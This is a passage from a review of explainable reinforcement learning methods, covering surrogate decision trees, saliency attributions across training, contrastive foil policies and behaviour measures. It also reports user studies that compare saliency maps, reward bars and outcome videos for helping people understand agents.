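For the DQN agent in Lunar Lander, the tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, yet the regression achieved a far higher return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants a simpler controller. For an explanation, fidelity seems more important, because a substitute with almost twice the agent's return must be doing something different. An engineer who studied the regression's equations could easily miss the flaw that limited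 the agent's return.

The substitutes are also less readable than they look. The printed trees have three levels, but the returns come from the full trees. In the Atari games, the inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that an image network computes from the screen. One rule for Ms. Pac-Man chooses action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A person can follow this rule but learns nothing from it about ghosts or pellets. The Lunar Lander trees are much easier to understand. One rule fires the main engine if the vertical velocity is at most −0.1 and the angular velocity is at most 0.02.

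### Following attributions through training

If an agent improves and starts to visit new states, its average credits can change even for inputs that it uses exactly as before. Beylier and colleagues avoid this by drawing saliency maps for the same 50 inputs throughout training, so any change in the averages must come from the network's weights.

In Breakout, credit moved from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle before the agents' rewards noticeably improved. The large differences between algorithms in how much credit the bricks received appeared only later. In the researchers' own versions of Pong, credit went first to the displayed scores, then to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to the agent's own paddle. The last shift coincided with better play. A developer could use such a sequence to see where a training run has stalled, which the reward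 alone would not show.

Another of their tests used a simulated arm with muscles, which had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. Attribution was higher for the arm's sense of its own position than for vision. Since the buttons never moved, the researchers suspected that the agents had memorized where to reach. They trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm at random, and for these agents attribution to the sight of the buttons was significantly higher.

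This fits the suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because the two groups differ in skill as well as in what they had to look at. The new agents scored much lower, averaging −4.5 against 76.4. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the original agents and see whether they miss.

Using fixed inputs also narrows what the averages describe, because every image must contain all the objects under study, with none overlapping. This excludes a Ms. Pac-Man frame without any fruit, or one in which a ghost is on top of Pac-Man. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that adding up credit by object can also obscure relations between objects, such as distance and speed.

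### Turning a question into a foil policy

Explaining a policy by contrast requires a second policy to compare it with. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) builds one from the user's question. In its example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right, past a forest, traps and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up.

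The method adds a second set of values, Q_I, to the agent's own Q-values, Q_t:

Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)

The foil policy chooses actions from Q_f in the same way that the agent chooses them from Q_t. To learn Q_I, the program simulates the user's plan and gives each action in it a bonus, which should be large enough to outweigh the agent's own preference. (The printed formula subtracts the two actions' rewards in the wrong order, so an action with a lower immediate reward would get a penalty instead.) The bonus shrinks with the distance *d* from the current state by the factor

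w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

At a distance of 3σ, the factor is about 0.0001 and the foil policy has returned to the agent's usual behaviour. The designer decides how long the foil lasts by choosing σ.

This could stop the vehicle at the junction from turning back after one step down the lower road. With distance measured in steps and σ set to 2, the factor falls to 0.02 after four steps, so the vehicle would probably still turn back before the end. With σ set to 10, the factor is still 0.78 at the start of the sixth and last step, so a bonus about 30% larger than the agent's preference would keep the vehicle on the lower road throughout. The user would then learn that the lower road is shorter, which they could not learn from the Q-values alone.

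Van der Waa and colleagues use bonuses, rather than forcing the agent to follow the user's plan exactly, so that the foil policy can still depart from the plan where that brings more reward in the long run. As a result, the policy in the comparison may differ slightly from the one the user asked about.

To compare the two policies, the program uses a model of the environment, which it may have to learn, to predict the next *n* steps under each policy. Classifiers translate the predicted states and actions into terms a user can understand, such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest". The explanation then lists the consequences that appear on the agent's path but not on the foil's, or all those that appear on either path but not both.

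In its simplest form, the method follows only the most likely next state at each step. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of going as predicted, the agent has only a 35% chance of following the whole path. A trap beside the path would never appear in the explanation, even if the agent fell into it on one trip in ten. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a model of all possible paths could replace the single path.

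In a pilot study, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for the grid and said which one helped them more to understand the agent. Some explanations covered the next action and others the whole policy. They then said which properties of the explanations had guided their choices. They tended to prefer explanations that addressed the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The researchers warn that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial. The study also measured only people's preferences and did not test whether the explanations helped them predict what the agent would do.

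### Listing where two policies differ

The paths of two policies can differ in many states even if the policies disagree in only one, because a single different turn leads to a different route. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* therefore describes a method that lists only the states where the policies make different choices that matter. A state counts as diverging if it meets two conditions:

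- The policies' most likely actions differ, or their probabilities differ by more than a set amount.
- The most likely next states differ, or their probabilities differ by more than a set amount.

The second condition leaves out states where two different actions lead to the same place. To find the diverging states, the program simulates the policies and splits each run in two whenever the policies diverge. It then fits simple rules that group these states into regions. The user chooses which outcomes to compare, and the program reports each as better or worse, or as unknown if the data are too uncertain to tell the policies apart.

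In one test, an agent had to cross a flat area to reach a goal, and the user wanted it to stay inside a band on the way. The explanation of the optimal policy listed three changes from the current policy. The agent would go north instead of east in one region, and east instead of south in two others. Together, these changes would increase the reward but reduce the time in the band.

The user can also limit the number of changes, and the program looks for the best policy within that limit. With a limit of two, it found a policy that earned less reward than the optimal one but stayed in the band longer. Limiting the changes helps a clinician or an engineer who has to approve a new policy, because the whole change can be described in a sentence or two. So far the evidence comes from this task and another with 11 states.

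The explanation gives one overall result for all three changes, so the user can't tell which of them reduces the agent's time in the band. One could find out by simulating all eight combinations of the changes and using Shapley values to divide the overall result among the three changes.

A more serious problem is that the method uses only the most likely next state. Suppose two actions normally lead to the same state, but one of them has a 2% chance of a crash. The probabilities of the normal result are then 100% and 98%. Unless the designer sets the threshold below 2 percentage points, the explanation will leave out this difference, although it may be the most important one between the policies.

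A contrast also doesn't explain anything the policies share. In the 11-state task, the explanation for starting points where the two policies make the same choices is only that they "act the same". If an old and a new driving policy both follow other cars too closely, an engineer could read a complete account of their differences without learning that they do.

In 2021, Gajcin and colleagues compared policies trained with different weights on the parts of the reward. Such pairs are useful because the weights suggest why the policies differ. For example, one vehicle may brake earlier because its designers penalized crashes more heavily. This explanation still needs checking, since the other vehicle may have learned less about when to brake. Comparing the two vehicles' total Q-values would not settle this. If one is penalized 10 points for a crash and the other 100, the totals are in different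 units. Predictions of how often each vehicle will crash, before the weights are applied, would be comparable.

### Making a pattern of behaviour the target

Rachum and colleagues propose explaining behavior at a level between the single decision and the whole policy. Their example is a music service that plays the same song for 10% of all requests. No single play is a mistake, so there is nothing to explain about any one action. An explanation of the whole policy would also cover everything the service does well.

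They define a behaviour measure as any function *m* that gives a policy a number, with higher numbers for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. To measure tailgating, for example, one can collect a set D of observations in which the car ahead is close, and calculate

m(π) = average over D of [1 − π(slower | o)]

where π(slower | o) is the probability that the policy slows down given observation *o*. If a policy slows down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three such observations, its tailgating score is 0.4. A preference can also be a behaviour measure, such as the probability of overtaking minus the probability of staying in lane.

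Rachum and colleagues defined such a measure and tracked it through training. They trained an agent to drive on a simulated four-lane highway and picked six observations in which steering left, steering right or speeding up had led to a crash within two steps. Their measure is the average probability that the agent repeats those actions. The agent's survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85 over the first 4 million training steps, after which it learned to drive faster and crashed more often. The researchers explain that the agent gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost from the added crashes. They found this by examining the parts of the reward and did not need the behaviour measure.

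They only propose the next step, which is to explain the measure itself. They describe how three existing methods could take *m* as their target:

- Data attribution would find the training experiences that raised or lowered *m*.
- Shapley values would divide *m* among the input features.
- A method called COUNTERPOL would search for the smallest change to the policy that brings *m* to a chosen level.

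They implemented none of these. The paper's sample result, in which the distance to the car ahead contributes +0.23, is a hypothetical illustration.

The Shapley-value version should be straightforward for a measure like tailgating. Because Shapley values are linear, each feature's credit for the average over D is the average of its local credits for the same action probabilities. Choosing D to fit the question also reduces the problem of cancelling signs. The obstacle's average credit for Q(Left) could be 0 over all the vehicle's states, but it is +2 over the states with an obstacle on the right. The user can give rare situations as much weight as they want, so the 2% of the time when the road is blocked need not be lost in the average.

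Choosing the observations is difficult. Rachum and colleagues point out that a measure of overtaking based on cars 20 metres ahead could give a low score to a policy that overtakes at 10 metres. Overtaking also takes several actions at different times, so a good measure would have to combine them. A policy may also behave arbitrarily in situations it never reaches. A vehicle that always keeps its distance could get a high tailgating score because its network has never learned what to do when another car is close. Reporting how often the vehicle reaches the situations in D would help an engineer distinguish it from one that actually tailgates.

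## What people learn from each kind of explanation

Measures such as fidelity compare an explanation with the agent, so they can't show whether anyone understands the agent better after reading the explanation. Testing that requires a study with people, and such studies are fairly rare. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

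Researchers often ask participants questions with right answers, such as what the agent will do next or which reward it values most. They also ask how satisfied or confident participants feel. The two measures often give different results, so an explanation that people like may not be useful.

### Saliency maps, reward bars or both

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, made the most direct comparison between the two kinds of explanation. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Each turn, the agent had to attack one of the four quarters of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damage to itself or its friends.

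A control group saw only the game and the agent's actions. One group also saw reward bars, which gave the predicted total of each reward component for every available action. Another saw saliency maps instead of the bars. The maps showed how much each predicted total changed when the program altered an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy. The fourth group saw both the bars and the maps.

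At each of 14 decisions, people first predicted what the agent would attack and then saw its choice and the explanation. At the end, they wrote a description of how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions against a list of four basic concepts, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). This doesn't show that both explanations together are better than the bars alone, because one group can differ significantly from the control when another narrowly fails to. When the groups were pooled, people who had seen bars scored significantly higher than people who had not (p = 0.012). Half of the people in each pooled group had also seen maps, so the maps can't easily explain the difference. The same comparison for maps fell short of significance (p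 = 0.086).

The written descriptions suggest that people learned different things from the bars and the maps. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximize its score, 36 had seen bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps. The evidence for a special benefit from the maps is weak, because about half of all participants saw each kind of explanation, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 in favor of maps would arise by chance about one time in seven.

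The best evidence that the bars help is that eight people noticed a flaw in the agent's predictions, and all eight had seen bars. The agent predicted large penalties for harming its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned its values with SARSA, so they reflected the random attacks it made while exploring. Juozapaitis and colleagues had objected to SARSA for this reason, and some people with no training in AI noticed the effect.

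Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. At four decisions, at least 75% of the control group, which saw no explanations, predicted correctly. At three others, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst. One person in the control group correctly predicted an attack by reasoning that the target had the lowest health of any enemy. Some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen.

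The bars and maps sometimes helped participants predict choices that seemed odd. About three quarters of participants failed to predict that the agent would attack an enemy fort instead of a tank that threatened a friend, and most of those who succeeded had seen bars. But everyone who had only bars got another decision wrong, apparently because they didn't realize how much the agent's own health mattered.

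Using both explanations also took a lot of time. At every decision, having both maps and bars added more time, relative to the control group, than the sum of what each added alone. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the mental effort of using both as disproportionately high.

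People predicted each action before they saw its explanation, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions. This tests general understanding well, but it can't show whether an explanation helps someone judge the decision it explains. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similarly weak result for attribution. Maps of important objects and plain screenshots were equally helpful for predicting what a Pac-Man agent would do.

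### Adding maps or bars to scenes of play

An engineer could learn something about an agent by watching it play, but most of a long recording may be uninformative. To choose scenes for a summary, a method called HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by how much the agent's choice matters according to its Q-values. A version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also leaves out states too similar to ones already in the summary.

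*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) measured the importance of scenes in Ms. Pac-Man by the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values. It avoided the lowest Q-value because the agents had seldom tried some actions, whose values could be arbitrarily low. The method picks scenes by contrasting two actions, but viewers never see that contrast.

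Huber and colleagues added saliency maps to important scenes from an agent's play. Septon, Huber and colleagues added reward bars in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). Both studies compared important scenes with randomly picked ones, and each participant saw one of the four combinations of scenes and explanations. The designs otherwise differ considerably.

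| | Huber and colleagues | Septon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Ms. Pac-Man | Highway driving; Ms. Pac-Man |
| Participants | 133 | 127; 159 |
| Scenes with the added explanation | Videos with maps drawn over them | Still images beside bars |
| Scenes without it | The same videos without maps | Videos |
| Questions | Which objects matter to the agent? Which of two agents plays better? | Which of two rewards does the agent put first? |

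In Huber and colleagues' study, the choice of scenes mattered more than the maps. The next table includes a score for choosing objects, which adds a point for each correct object and subtracts one for each wrong object, across three agents.

| Scenes | Maps | Score for choosing objects | Better agent identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
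| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

None of the improvements from the maps was statistically significant, though the rise from 54% to 65% came closest (p = 0.062). The researchers were looking for improvements, but the fall from 1.50 to 0.73 suggests maps may even have misled people when the scenes were uninformative. With important scenes, people who saw maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088), mainly because they noticed that the agents responded most to the area around Pac-Man.

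Even people who had seen the maps mentioned them in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers. In pilot tests, an agent that had not yet learned what was important produced widely spread highlighting, which some people took as a sign of a good agent because it seemed to be considering more information. Maps are also hard to follow in video, which is why Septon and colleagues used still images for their reward bars.

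The bars significantly improved people's answers in both of Septon and colleagues' games, whether the scenes were important or random, and the effect was particularly clear in Ms. Pac-Man (p < 0.001). Choosing important scenes over random ones made no significant difference overall when people saw the bars. Without the bars, it helped in Ms. Pac-Man but not in highway driving.

But the task suited the bars unusually well. Participants had to say which reward an agent prioritized, and the bars showed the agent's predicted total for each reward. One participant said the preference was clear from the graph. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to their task. In Ms. Pac-Man, they also used both the agents' Q-values and their play to decide which answers were correct. People could therefore score well by reading the tallest bar without learning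 how the agent would behave.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers showed bars only for the action the agent chose, because several of the game's actions have the same effect. Participants saw how one Q-value divided into rewards, but not why the agent rejected the alternatives, so the result isn't evidence that contrasts between actions help either. In the highway game, participants saw bars for every action, but the improvement was less clear. The two games differ in many other ways, so we can't tell how much showing the alternatives contributed.

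Small differences remained hard to see even with bars. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With bars and important scenes, people judged this agent correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars and random scenes. Without bars, the figures were 26% for important scenes and 18% for random ones. For a Ms. Pac-Man agent that valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills, the best groups were right only about 30% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible answers, which included "no preference", would have given about 33%.

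These two studies asked participants different questions, so they don't show that reward bars work and saliency maps fail. Huber and colleagues did not ask which reward an agent prioritized, and Septon and colleagues did not ask which of two agents played better. Saliency maps might also have done better on still images than on video. Anderson and colleagues' study is a better basis for comparing bars with maps because its participants all watched the same agent and answered the same questions.

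### Showing what follows the other action

Reward bars show predicted totals, which may be hard to picture as events. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents a method, COViz, that shows people the events instead. COViz simulates the outcomes of the agent's chosen action and its second-best action from the same state. In a highway game, the video shows the agent's car in green and a red rectangle where the car would have been after the second-best action.

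The simulator forces only the first action and then lets the agent follow its usual policy for seven steps. The contrast therefore has the same weakness as the vehicle that turns back after one step down the lower road. When the researchers picked scenes by the gap between Q-values, the agent often returned to its original path and the two futures looked almost identical. They instead picked scenes where the two futures ended in states with very different values:

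importance = |V(state after the chosen action and *k* more steps) − V(state after the alternative and *k* more steps)|

They set *k* to 7. This makes the videos more informative, but people see the choices with the largest predicted consequences rather than typical ones.

In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation. In the second, each of 49 people saw outcome videos for one agent, reward bars for another and a combination of the two for a third. Participants in both studies judged which of two kinds of driving each agent prioritized. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7.

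| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos of selected scenes | 31% | – | 5.40 |
| Outcome videos (COViz) | 42% | 40% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| Outcome videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

Combining outcome videos with reward bars was significantly better than using either alone in both studies, while the two did not differ significantly from each other. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than random but don't state what score guessing would give. If each question had only two possible answers, guessing would give 50%, which is higher than either explanation achieved alone. With a third answer for no preference, it would give 33%.

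According to the description of the displays, the bars alone showed the value of the chosen action, while the combination of video and bars also included bars for the alternative. If so, some of the improvement could have come from comparing the two sets of bars rather than from watching the outcomes. Testing a group that saw both sets of bars without a video would settle this.

Amitai and colleagues' participants coped better with two explanations than Anderson and colleagues' did, probably in part because they could look at the explanations again while answering. They also had to infer a few stable preferences, whereas Anderson and colleagues' participants had to predict a new action each time.

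People did not like the combination much, though. In the second study, 57% ranked outcome videos first and 53% ranked the combination last, although it led to the most correct answers. One participant called it "too confusing". The combination always came last in the session, so tiredness might have lowered its ranking and practice might have raised participants' accuracy with it. Practice can't explain its success in the first study, where each person saw only one type of explanation. People in that study were most satisfied with ordinary videos, which led to the fewest correct answers, but the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

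### Contrasting a policy with one people already know

A contrastive explanation can also save effort by leaving out what a person already knows. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested this for whole policies in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* Participants predicted how a character would move through a maze of 20 by 20 squares.

A complete explanation was a decision tree that gave an action for every state. A contrastive explanation was a tree that gave an action only where the policy differed from that of another character, Alice, and showed "same as Alice" elsewhere. Participants had to memorize Alice's policy, which was to move up in the lower half of the maze, down in the upper half, and stay put if something was in the way. When the researchers checked halfway through the contrastive questions, 98% remembered it.

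Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large ones had nine or ten. Each of 51 people answered questions with both types of tree in all four combinations of size.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct: complete | Correct: contrastive | Faster answers | Rated easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete | Complete |
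| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete | No significant difference |

Complete trees were better by at least one measure whenever they were no larger than the contrastive tree. When the contrastive tree was smaller, neither type had a significant advantage. The differences in accuracy were not significant, even for small contrastive trees, where accuracy was 92%. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so they treated response time as the main measure.

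This result is a reason not to assume that a shorter explanation is easier to use. For half of the contrastive questions, the tree's answer was "same as Alice", so people had to find that answer and then work out what Alice would do. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping her policy in mind may have made the contrastive trees harder to use.

But the task barely tested the main advantage of the contrastive trees. Predicting an action in any state requires knowing the complete policy, whereas a list of differences is most useful for answering questions about those differences. For example, an engineer who knows an old driving policy well might want to know where a new one differs. In a fairer test, people would look for the differences between a policy they had known for longer than a few minutes and a new one too large to describe completely on one screen.

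These trees also differ from a contrast between two actions because they show what the character does but give no reasons for it, such as a lower risk of a crash. The researchers generated the maze policies from random rules, so no rewards or goals could have supplied reasons. The study therefore can't show whether people benefit from learning why an agent prefers Left to Right.

### Identifying an agent's goal

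Towers and colleagues tested whether people could tell what an agent was trying to achieve. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 people saw four types of explanation and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

One explanation was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. Another used temporal reward decomposition to describe the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The third described the agent's next action in words, and the fourth was a saliency map from SARFA. The table also shows how often people were confident or very confident, and how often they were right in those cases.

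| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the videos let people identify all four goals clearly more often than chance. The result for expected rewards came mostly from the agent that was trying to lose a life, whose goal people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify its goal from the sign alone. Accuracy with expected rewards was close to chance for the other three goals.

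With SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life wanted to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network disagreed about which features matter for a goal. I think a more basic problem is also that opposite goals can depend on the same features. An agent that wants to survive and one that wants to die both need to know where the ghosts are, so even perfectly faithful maps could look alike.

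People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation poorly predicted their accuracy. They rated the descriptions of the next action almost as highly as the videos, but were right barely half as often with the descriptions. They rated expected rewards lowest, but had the second-highest accuracy with them. With descriptions of the next action, people who were very confident were right only 21% of the time. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones.

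This is a serious problem for debugging because an engineer who is confidently wrong may approve the agent, whereas one who feels unsure will probably run another test. Septon and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in the highway game, where bars improved people's answers without making them more confident or satisfied. In both cases, asking people whether an explanation helped them would have been misleading.

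Towers and colleagues did not test any contrast between actions. SARFA's calculations compare the chosen action with the others, but the participants saw a map that identified no alternative. The expected rewards also covered only what the agent planned to do. The low scores for maps are therefore not evidence that contrasts would have done better. The success of the videos is also hard to interpret, because no group simply watched the agents play, and such a group might have done just as well.

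The researchers also report that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing. Each person answered only four questions about each type of explanation, and the survey had no attention checks after the introduction. These problems could have lowered all the scores, but they don't easily explain why people did so much better with videos.

### Do people want contrasts?

Miller's survey of the social sciences is the usual source for the claim that people want contrastive explanations. Some studies of AI systems support it. *Supporting human-agent communication for explainable planning in spatial-temporal planning problems* reports that participants found contrastive questions helpful for comparing and changing plans. But the planner was not a deep reinforcement learning agent, and the evidence is participants' own opinions. In Amitai and colleagues' second study, most people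 ranked a contrast between two outcomes first. Van der Waa and colleagues' pilot study compared preferences among different contrasts, so it can't show that people prefer contrasts to other explanations.

The evidence that contrastive explanations help people perform tasks better is mixed. Anderson and colleagues' reward bars, which covered all the available actions, improved people's descriptions of the agent but not their predictions. Amitai and colleagues' outcome videos were most useful when combined with reward bars. Narayanan and colleagues' contrastive trees had no significant advantage, even when they were shorter.

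However, these experiments seldom tested the situation Miller's argument is about, in which a person asks "why this rather than that?" because they expected something else. Amitai and colleagues always used the agent's second-best action as the foil, whatever the viewer expected. Narayanan and colleagues chose the contrasting policy themselves. If a driver wonders why a car didn't brake, a comparison between two lane changes may be accurate and still not answer the question. A better experiment would ask people what they expected the agent to do, then use that action as the foil for some participants and a different action for others.

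None of these studies isolates the effect of contrast either. Anderson and colleagues' bars differed from their maps in two ways: they described rewards instead of input features, and they let people compare actions. To separate these effects, researchers could train one agent with reward components and give different groups the following explanations of the same decisions:

| | One Q-value | Difference between two Q-values |
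|---|---|---|
| Input features | A map for the chosen action | A map for the preference |
| Reward components | Bars for the chosen action | Bars for the difference |

A fifth group would see only the agent's play. Everyone would have the same amount of time and see the same scenes as still images. Each person could then be asked to predict the agent's action in new states, identify its goal, find a planted fault and say what would happen after the foil. *CausalXRL* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about what will happen a few steps after a given state, a format that would suit the last task. People should rate their confidence in every answer so that the researchers can see which explanations make them confidently wrong.

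Contrastive explanations could also hide how good or bad the agent's situation is. In the first vehicle example, the credits for the preference should stop people from thinking that an empty tank would change the decision, but people who see only those credits might not notice that it makes the vehicle's prospects much worse. Testing people on both the decision and the prospects would show whether contrast improves understanding in general or only helps people predict choices.
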